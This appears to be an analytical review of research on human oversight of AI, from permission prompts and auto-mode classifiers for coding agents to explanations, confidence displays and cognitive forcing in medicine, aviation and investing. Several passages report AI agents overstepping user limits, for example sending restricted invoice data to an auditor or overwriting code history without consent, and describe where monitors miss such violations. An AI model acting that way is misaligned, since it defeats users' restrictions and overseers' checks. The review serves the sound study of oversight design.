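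Some prompts are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example a request to run a setup script whose name did not indicate its contents.

### Showing the consequence of an action

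Hossain and colleagues study a case in which even an attentive person would be misled. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted and the file name looks harmless, so a person would have to know how the agent made the file to see the violation.

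Adding the exact details of the action to the short description reduced unsafe approvals from 55% to 43%. A third version, which also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of events, reduced them to 32.5%. A fourth version gave the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in a sentence, for example that the file came from raw rows and would go to the auditor. With this version, unsafe approvals fell to 24.2%.

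Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it was about eight percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 20 points to an increase of 4. People took a median of 33 seconds to decide with the organised version, 39 with the log and 16 with the short description. Both detailed versions felt like much more work than the short description. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, the summary didn't help, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 in each version.

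A summary also depends on the monitor that produces it. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89% of 120 violations, so the reviewer would never have seen some of them. An extra 17 seconds per request is acceptable for a payment but not for hundreds of commands in an afternoon, so a designer must also choose when to ask.

### Choosing when to pause

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) points out that Horvitz's rule covers single decisions. In a long task, errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without error only about 35% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, she may have to search the whole history for the first mistake, and the agent must redo everything after it. But checking every step may take her as much work as doing the task herself.

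Zhou and colleagues place the checks to minimise the expected time for the whole task. For each possible interval between checks, they add the time to check the result to the expected time to find the first error, correct it and redo the steps, given how likely an error is at each step. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the best schedule. As in Horvitz's rule, an unreliable agent should stop more often, and longer checks should happen less often.

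In a test with 48 people, simulated shopping, image-editing and game tasks of 8 to 16 steps took an average of 229 seconds with pauses at the calculated points and 265 seconds with a check only at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. Thirty-nine people preferred the pauses. The pauses reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

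The result is about saving time rather than safety. The calculation assumes that people recognise an error when they check, but participants in the authors' preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. It also measures a mistake only by the time spent repairing it, which makes no sense for an email already sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

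### Reviewing the plan

Early errors do the most harm, so it makes sense to ask users before the agent starts. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That's plausible, since plans concern users' goals and users see far fewer of them. But many of the rejections may just mean that users preferred another approach, so they don't show that plan review catches dangerous actions.

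Reviewing a plan before the agent acts can't catch every mistake, because a plan leaves details open. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) describes a design in which users edit a written plan and then stay involved as the agent carries it out. For each step, the agent has to predict a specific action and fill in its parameters. If an approved plan includes the sensible step "Pay the supplier", the agent can still send the payment to the wrong account.

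### Deciding many requests at once

An interface can also reduce interruptions by letting people set one rule for many future requests. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. The number of prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9. But these participants and their rules together blocked about 40% of the agent's unwanted actions, compared with 60% for people who approved every action individually.

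Only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead ran under an "allow" rule. A person explicitly approved the other 133. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the unwanted actions triggered a prompt, and participants approved 67% of those. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already taken precautions, though the study can't show this. Yan assigned some later participants directly to this group to even out the numbers, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably shorter.

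Programmers write much broader rules. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Letting a model approve

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and the agent usually has to find another way. The user supervises the agent ("on the loop") instead of approving its actions ("in the loop"), but gets the decisions back after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

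Many experienced users had already made that move themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. That may be so, but an agent that runs without prompts also gives its user more to interrupt, and the figures don't show whether people step in before the agent does any damage.

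The automatic reviewer did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands. It caught 800 that people had approved and missed only six that people caught. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937, which is almost no improvement. Anthropic published these figures about its own classifier to justify the new default, and the testers had little reason to care about the files.

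The classifier did worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Long and Chilton describe the same mistake with the payment card. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

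## Recommendations, explanations and making the person think first

A careful reviewer improves on an AI only if she overturns more of its mistakes than of its correct answers. This applies to a programmer reading a permission prompt and to a midwife, who can accept or reject an AI's suggested test as a second opinion. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini describe clinicians as often relying too much or too little on second-opinion systems.

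### When a second opinion helps

For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers determine how often the person and the AI together reach the right answer:

- a is the AI's accuracy.
- c is the share of its correct advice that the person follows.
- w is the share of its wrong advice that the person follows.

She ends up right if the AI is right and she follows it, or if the AI is wrong and she rejects it, since rejecting one of two options means choosing the other. This gives:

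Joint accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − w)

Suppose the midwives in a clinic follow 90% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, and the AI is 80% accurate. In 100 cases, the AI gives 80 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones. The midwives reject 8 of the correct recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones, so they get 80 cases right, the same number the AI would have got right alone.

Now the clinic buys a model that is 95% accurate, and the midwives keep their habits. In every 100 cases, they follow 85.5 of the 95 correct recommendations and reject 2 of the 5 wrong ones, so joint accuracy is 87.5%. That is higher than before, but 7.5 percentage points lower than the model would achieve alone. With the old model, their review did not lower accuracy. The same habits lower accuracy more as the AI improves, because there are more correct recommendations to reject and fewer mistakes to catch.

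The midwives are more accurate than the AI only if (1 − w)/(1 − c) is greater than a/(1 − a). This means they must be more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice when the AI is 80% accurate, and more than 19 times as likely when it is 95% accurate. If they still caught 40% of the mistakes, they would have to follow about 98% of the correct advice to match the 95% accurate AI.

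The formula counts a missed case of diabetes and an unnecessary test as equally bad. It also doesn't account for decisions with more than two options, where someone can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. And "following" here includes cases in which the midwife would have reached the same answer by herself, so c and w measure agreement more than influence. But they do separate how often people agree with the AI from how well they distinguish its good advice from its bad, which an accuracy score mixes together.

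### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value in the table means that the combination did worse.

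| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
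| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but relying on whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, would have helped more. Combining the two worked better on creative tasks than on decisions. The average gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from just 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

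The last two rows are the most useful to a designer. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people alone were 55% accurate. Together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. For classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference can't be explained by a more accurate AI being harder to improve on. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. That seems plausible, and it would mean that second opinions work worst for people who are bad at the task, even though they need the help most.

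Adding an explanation or showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the results, and neither did the type of participant. Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may want to give explanations and confidence displays less attention. That goes a bit far, because the experiments varied enormously, and an average over many kinds of explanation, across different tasks and participants, can hide a good one. A firmer conclusion is that there was little variety in how the person and the AI worked together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task into parts beforehand and gave each part to the person or the AI, which is too few to establish whether this works better.

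The result may also depend on when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. But a later update makes it hard to argue that the problem was going away. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to the 2024 meta-analysis, covers 1,955 effect sizes and finds that combinations beat people alone by 0.53. They did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so it doesn't show that combinations have become worse. Only 171 of the effect sizes could be used in the second comparison, because the rest lacked a score for the AI alone.

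An average loss can also come from either kind of mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. But the AI and the radiologist work from the same image, so a shadow that misleads one may also mislead the other. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

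*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) appears to show another case of under-reliance. Five cardiologists each assessed 200 heart scans, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI identified all 100 severe cases, but its help did not improve the cardiologists' diagnosis rates. With the AI, they did agree more with one another, report faster and make better referrals for further investigation. A cardiologist who orders more tests has made some use of the AI's warning without adopting its diagnosis, so the amount of under-reliance a study finds depends on which actions count as following the AI. At least one author works for the company Echo IQ.

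### Why explanations raise agreement

Many designers hoped that explanations would help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. If a midwife could see why a model had labelled a woman high risk, she could reject the label when the reasons were bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's help did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

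It matters that the AI was no better than the participants. Suppose an explanation makes the midwives in the earlier example agree more with everything, so that they follow 95% of correct advice and 65% of wrong advice. With an AI that is 80% accurate, joint accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. Judged by accuracy alone, the explanation would appear to help, but the midwives are no better at telling good advice from bad, and in every 100 cases they now follow 13 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 12. This may be why, as Bansal and colleagues observed, earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best team.

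Newer experiments give little reason to expect more from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, and the explanation did not raise it further. Their average confidence rating rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation, though part of that increase may come from seeing the same question a third time. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet accuracy stayed well below that, so many people were rejecting good advice even after seeing the explanations.

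*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) didn't find even a rise in confidence from explanations. It compared explaining the AI's uncertainty, explaining its verdict, and giving no explanation. The three groups were about equally confident and gave similar ratings of how much they relied on the AI. The AI's certainty did affect their confidence, which averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

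One reason explanations don't help people find mistakes may be that people don't study them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that checking each explanation takes more effort than people want to spend, so they form a general idea of how competent the AI is and act on that. People then treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

Many explanations would not reveal a mistake even to someone who studied them. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model, and Shapley values measure how much each input contributed to the model's output. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, argue that neither lets a physician verify the prediction. The two reasons on the clinic screen have the same weakness, because the panel would list them whether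 the label was right or wrong.

An explanation helps the reader catch a mistake only if it contains something she can check against what she already knows. If the panel gives "previous diabetes in pregnancy" as a reason and the midwife knows that this is the woman's first pregnancy, she has good reason to reject the label. The explanations for most wrong labels will contain no such error, because the record is accurate and only the model's conclusion is wrong.

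People do react when an explanation makes no sense to them. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study of physicians who had tried a decision support system, some said they could no longer follow its reasoning and went back to their own assessment. That is sensible if confusing explanations usually accompany wrong advice, but otherwise it only makes people reject more advice, whether right or wrong.

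### Showing how reliable the advice is

An interface can instead show how likely the advice is to be right, using the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in the present case, or its record on similar past cases. Overall accuracy is the easiest to provide, but it is the same for every patient, so it can't help the midwife decide which recommendations to doubt.

A model's confidence varies from case to case, and this information is useful if the model is well calibrated. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) defines calibration as the match between confidence and accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right in 90% of the cases in which it is 90% confident. Many machine-learning models, especially deep-learning models, are poorly calibrated, and correcting this is technically difficult.

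Even perfect calibration has limits. In a yes-or-no decision, a calibrated model's confidence in its preferred answer is never below 50%, so someone with no information of her own should accept every recommendation if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A confidence of 55% is useful mainly to someone who knows something the model doesn't, because her knowledge could be enough to change the decision. The midwife who has heard about the sister's diabetes should give much less weight to a "low risk" label at 55% confidence than to one at 98%.

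Showing people an AI's uncertainty has a small measured benefit. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people became much more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction, and slightly more accurate still when they also saw its uncertainty. Their confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw both.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds of information. The study asked 272 people in the United States to judge whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Its confidence figure was the average probability that the trees gave.

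To show how the random forest had performed on similar cases, they trained a separate decision tree on the training data, replacing each person's income label with whether the random forest had been right. The tree sorted people into groups for whom the random forest tended to be right or wrong, and the display showed the random forest's accuracy in the relevant group next to its overall accuracy of 80%. The tree was only 66% accurate at predicting when the random forest would go wrong.

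The researchers also made the confidence and similar-case figures misleadingly high in half of the eight cases that the AI got wrong. In the other half, the figures were below 80%, as they should be. The table gives each group's score and how the display changed the odds of following the AI, compared with people who saw only its prediction. Odds are the number of times people followed the advice for each time they rejected it, and a value of 2 in the table means that the odds doubled.

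| What people saw | Correct answers | Odds of following correct advice | Odds of following wrong advice with a low figure | Odds of following wrong advice with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

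The overall accuracy figure raised agreement with good and bad advice by about the same factor, although the increase for bad advice could be chance. This is to be expected, since the figure is the same for every case. The other two displays helped people tell good advice from bad where the figures were informative, as people followed more correct advice and rejected more of the errors that came with a low figure. But people also followed more of the errors that came with a high figure. They seem to have acted on the figures, so the result depended largely on how good the figures were.

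*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, Gurney, Behzad and two others, 2026) applies the experiment to physicians. It argues that showing accuracy on similar cases was what helped, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The original data support this only weakly. People who saw confidence figures scored one point higher than those who saw similar-case figures. Confident errors misled people less often with the similar-case display than with the confidence display, but the difference was not statistically significant, and such errors misled people less often still when they saw only the prediction.

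There are other reasons to be careful about applying the result in a clinic. The participants were members of the public guessing incomes. Behzad and colleagues also tested the scores against a group without AI that they had collected separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. Still, both successful displays raised people's accuracy slightly above the AI's own 80%, which few second-opinion designs do. Before displaying confidence scores, a hospital should check how often the AI makes mistakes with high confidence.

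### Whether outcomes correct a wrong label

People who use a system every day might not need any of these displays, because they could learn from results when to trust it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should build such learning into their experiments, because people who can't learn can't adapt how they work with an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians the chance to learn from outcomes and found that they made poor use of it.

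Two experiments involved 223 people who said they were physicians, 105 in one and 118 in the other. Each participant considered 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically to the drug. For each patient, the participant chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, participants rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

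| | Drug works: "high" label | Drug works: "low" label | Drug useless: "high" label | Drug useless: "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 patients with a "low" label untreated, compared with about 3 of those with a "high" label. At these recovery rates, that meant roughly five fewer recoveries per physician in the "low" group. The physicians' attitudes to AI and their views of this system's reliability made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

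When the drug was useless, the average physician gave it to about 11 of the patients with a "low" label, of whom some 8 would recover, and withheld it from 19, of whom about 13 would recover. The two recovery rates are the same, so a physician who compared them could have seen that the drug didn't work. But among patients with a "high" label, a physician would see about 16 recover after treatment and have only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. Vinas and colleagues describe this as a causal illusion, in which people who often use a treatment and often see recoveries conclude that one causes the other. The "high" label strengthened the illusion by leading physicians to give the drug to more of those patients.

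The experiment does not show how much of the belief in the useless drug came from the AI, because no physicians worked without labels. Only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups can be attributed to the label. The physicians also had no other information, such as a medical history, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. As Vinas and colleagues concede, deferring to the label may have been reasonable for someone who knew nothing about the disease. But this defends the physicians' early choices better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

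Learning is harder in real clinics. The midwife gets test results days later, mixed up with other patients' results, and if she dismisses a suggestion she may never get a result. The outcomes she does see depend on her decisions, which depend partly on the AI. This makes it more important for the interface to compare the model's labels with the results for her, for example by showing how often women the model labelled low risk turned out to have diabetes.

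A clinic could also teach staff about the system before they use it. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians using advice on radiology cases, proposes a calibration phase in which staff work through test cases chosen to show the system's strengths and weaknesses. The best way to do this is still an open question. The training would at least show staff the system's mistakes on cases with known answers, but it couldn't prepare them for a system that gets worse afterward.

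### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case, or commit to an answer, before they use the AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist, a pause before diagnosis or an instruction to rule out an alternative can interrupt a doctor's quick first impression. Psychologists often explain this by distinguishing fast, intuitive thinking from slower, analytical thinking, which cognitive forcing is meant to prompt at the moment of the decision.

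Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and so recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

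In one forcing design, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they gave an answer first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a warning when the AI was unsure. Others had no AI. The table shows how well each group chose the ingredient to remove.

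| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but it did not improve accuracy across all questions. The figures imply that people in the forcing groups did somewhat worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. In the formula, forcing lowered both w and c. Forcing makes sense where wrong advice is common or especially harmful, but less so where the AI is nearly always right.

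When the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did much better than people with forcing (49% against 27%), so forcing removed only part of the harm from the bad suggestions. Forcing also had a weaker effect on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. There, it raised correct answers from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong, and the small fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant.

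The forcing designs take more effort. People rated them as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But the forcing groups' ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower than the other groups', and the difference could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy demanding mental work gained more than others on the full task, though both kinds of people improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove.

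Many physicians in *Nothing works without the doctor* already preferred to make a complete assessment of their own and then use the system's recommendation to question it. Others began with the recommendation. An interface that requires an answer before showing the recommendation would mostly change how the second group works, and add some typing for the first.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

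Most of these studies use an AI whose error rate stays the same. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked whether forcing would help physicians notice an AI that was breaking down. Each of the 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

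Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The others had to listen, classify the sound and rate their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. This forced them to think first, as the answer-first design did in the meal experiment, and it also showed what the physicians would have decided alone.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and requiring physicians to answer before seeing the advice did not prevent the decline. In the last block, physicians who had to answer first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. This contradicts Schlicker and colleagues' prediction, but it is weak evidence that having to answer first does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points.

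The study required physicians to answer each question before seeing the advice. These unassisted answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. From the second block onwards, though, the physicians' final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, because some of them abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the advice.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the share of wrong answers, about 42%, is also the share of wrong advice that the physicians followed. They had relied on the AI too little earlier, when it was right nine times out of ten. To score 81% then, they must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct recommendations. Simply telling them to trust the AI more, or less, would have helped in one part of the session and hurt in another.

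The problem may have had more to do with confidence than with a failure to think. Physicians in the group that answered first became less confident in their initial answers over the session, although those answers didn't become less accurate. Their trust in the AI also fell, but more slowly. As the AI disagreed with them more often, they seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted it. That is understandable in someone who has heard that the AI is 96% accurate and has no correct answers to compare with. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) argues that low confidence can lead to over-reliance and high confidence to under-reliance, which would fit this pattern.

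Few participants realised that the AI was failing. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, and 18 reported this when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The last block contained an extra clue, since the picture of the sound wave came from a different recording than the sound.

The trial has several limitations. The researchers call all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were medical students in their final year, and nearly half of the sample had no professional experience. The researchers edited the AI's recommendations by hand to produce the planned errors. Reliability only fell, always in the same order, and reached zero within 40 cases, whereas a real fault might be slight or come and go. In the last block, the mismatched picture may have confused people as much as the bad advice did. The participants had only a recording, with no patient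 to examine.

The two experiments on forcing conflict less than their headline results suggest. In both, people who got wrong advice did worse than people who got none, even after forcing. Forcing did reduce the harm in the meal experiment, where the AI's mistake was often easy to check. If it recommended replacing the broccoli, anyone could look at the photograph and see the pasta. A faint heart murmur is harder to verify, and the participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts as average. The meal experiment also pooled three kinds of forcing and compared them with an interface that showed explanations, which the heart-sound trial did not provide. The studies are too different to support even a guess, but they are consistent with forcing working best where people can settle the disagreement once they look.

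Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should share the job of detecting malfunctions, because they can track an AI's results over many patients. They also suggest that making an independent assessment first may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time per case. Neither measure helps a physician decide who is right when the AI disagrees with her own assessment. For that, she needs evidence about the case that she can check, such as the reasoning cues that Sivaraman and colleagues gave to physicians treating sepsis.

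## Supporting the steps of reasoning instead of giving the answer

Such evidence can be useful before the physician has reached an answer that the AI could support or contradict. An interface that supplies it early and leaves the conclusion to her gives process-oriented support, meaning that the AI helps with individual steps of a decision instead of giving a finished answer. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, advise designers to identify the part of a task that people find hardest and use the AI to help with it.

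For pathologists, the step that needs support may be finding a tiny tumour in a huge image. Lindvall and colleagues built a tool that shows the pathologist one suspicious region after another, without revealing how confident the model is. The pathologist decides what each region shows. The researchers set the model to flag too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in the flagged regions can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear.

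### What pilots see before an emergency

Airline pilots sometimes have to divert, which means landing somewhere other than the planned destination, for example because an engine has failed or a passenger is ill. They have to compare runways, weather and fuel for several airports, using separate tools that are often cumbersome. They start preparing before anything goes wrong, by keeping track of their surroundings and having a backup plan.

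Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built four versions of a tablet display for this decision. All four had a map and a table of nearby airports, with columns including runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel.

In the recommendation version, the display appeared only after an emergency had occurred and the pilot had entered its type. The system ranked the airports by a weighted score and marked up to three as recommended. Yellow and red cells showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed, which helped explain the ranking.

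In the version with continuous support, the pilot had the table throughout the flight, and the system never recommended an airport. Coloured cells marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, before the pilot had anything to decide. If an emergency occurred, the system adjusted the markings to suit it. For example, it would highlight a crosswind of 16 knots only when the plane was flying on one engine, because that wind may be critical then but unimportant on a normal flight. Another version combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency, and the baseline showed the table without AI.

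A pilot who starts with a recommended airport can use the coloured cells to check whether anything counts against it, which Zhang and colleagues call backward reasoning. The same cells also let a pilot who sees the wet runway an hour earlier reason forward from it to her own plan.

### Whether the pilots thought further

Thirty-two professional pilots, eight per version, dealt with three emergencies in a flight simulator while thinking aloud. Nearly all chose the same airport in the first two. The third tested over-reliance. About an hour before landing, the pilots learned that Hamburg airport had closed. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative, but it had no data on traffic, and many other flights to Hamburg would be heading there. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic, and how much faster each group had decided in an earlier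 emergency, an engine failure.

| Display | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved in the engine failure, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Table without AI | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendation group over-relied significantly more than the group without AI. Zhang and Reicherts later summarised the study as showing that continuous support led to less over-reliance than recommendations, but the numbers are too small to show this. The two groups differ by two pilots, which could easily be chance, and Zhang and colleagues compared each group only with the group without AI.

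The coloured cells may have misled pilots too. Berlin was a good choice, but its runway was slightly wet, and the display marked this in red. Pilots without AI also saw that the runway was wet but dismissed it as unimportant. Many pilots with AI also thought the runway was fine but found the red hard to ignore.

The pilots' reasoning is better evidence for continuous support than their choices are. Three pilots in the recommendation group set the recommendations aside to think of their own options, and two of these three were the only pilots in the group who thought of the traffic. In the medical emergency, which took place over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland, many pilots who had used the table beforehand had already picked Casablanca for urgent situations. When the combined version then recommended Casablanca, it confirmed their plan. Pilots who had only recommendations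 got the same advice but had to check it first, and took 82 seconds longer on average, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.07).

Preparation helped less when the emergency interrupted it. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, so they had to reorient themselves. Preparation also helped less when Hamburg airport closed, because pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing and the closure wasn't urgent.

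In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said they valued the quick overview most, and even the version without AI provided it. Seventeen wondered what the system took into account, for example whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve, while far fewer asked how the AI worked.

Pilots who had recommendations could also edit the criteria behind them. Some relaxed criteria they considered unimportant until the system recommended their favourite airport, then took this as confirmation, though it was weak evidence because they had changed the criteria to get that result. The feature was more useful to the one pilot who failed to get his favourite recommended, because he then reconsidered.

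The pilots flew alone, whereas airliners have two pilots who can correct each other. So the study can't show how much over-reliance would remain in a normal cockpit.

### Commenting on a person's own plan

Coloured cells suit facts that fit into columns, but a language model can also process reasons that people give in their own words. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare recommendations with feedback on a person's own reasoning.

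Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, each built a portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old investor. They chose from 31 exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one. They first worked alone, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each of two assistants, in random order.

RecommendAI listed funds to add or remove at the press of a button. ExtendAI required people to write down the trades they planned and their reasons, then returned the text with its comments inserted in bold. It was instructed to point out blind spots, such as overlap between funds, without recommending specific funds. One participant planned to choose between two biotechnology funds until reading a comment that they had different focuses and that holding both was an option.

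| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for the round | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average increase in countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Got new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Preferred this assistant | 11 people | 10 people |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes, but the evidence is weak. The increase in the number of countries varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 4.2, so a difference of 0.7 means little. The balance between industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. The researchers ran no significance tests because they considered the study exploratory.

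After using RecommendAI, twice as many people felt confident in their decision as were satisfied once they saw two simulated years of returns. People may have relied on RecommendAI too much. They may also have felt less responsible for its suggestions and blamed it when they lost money, as the researchers suggest.

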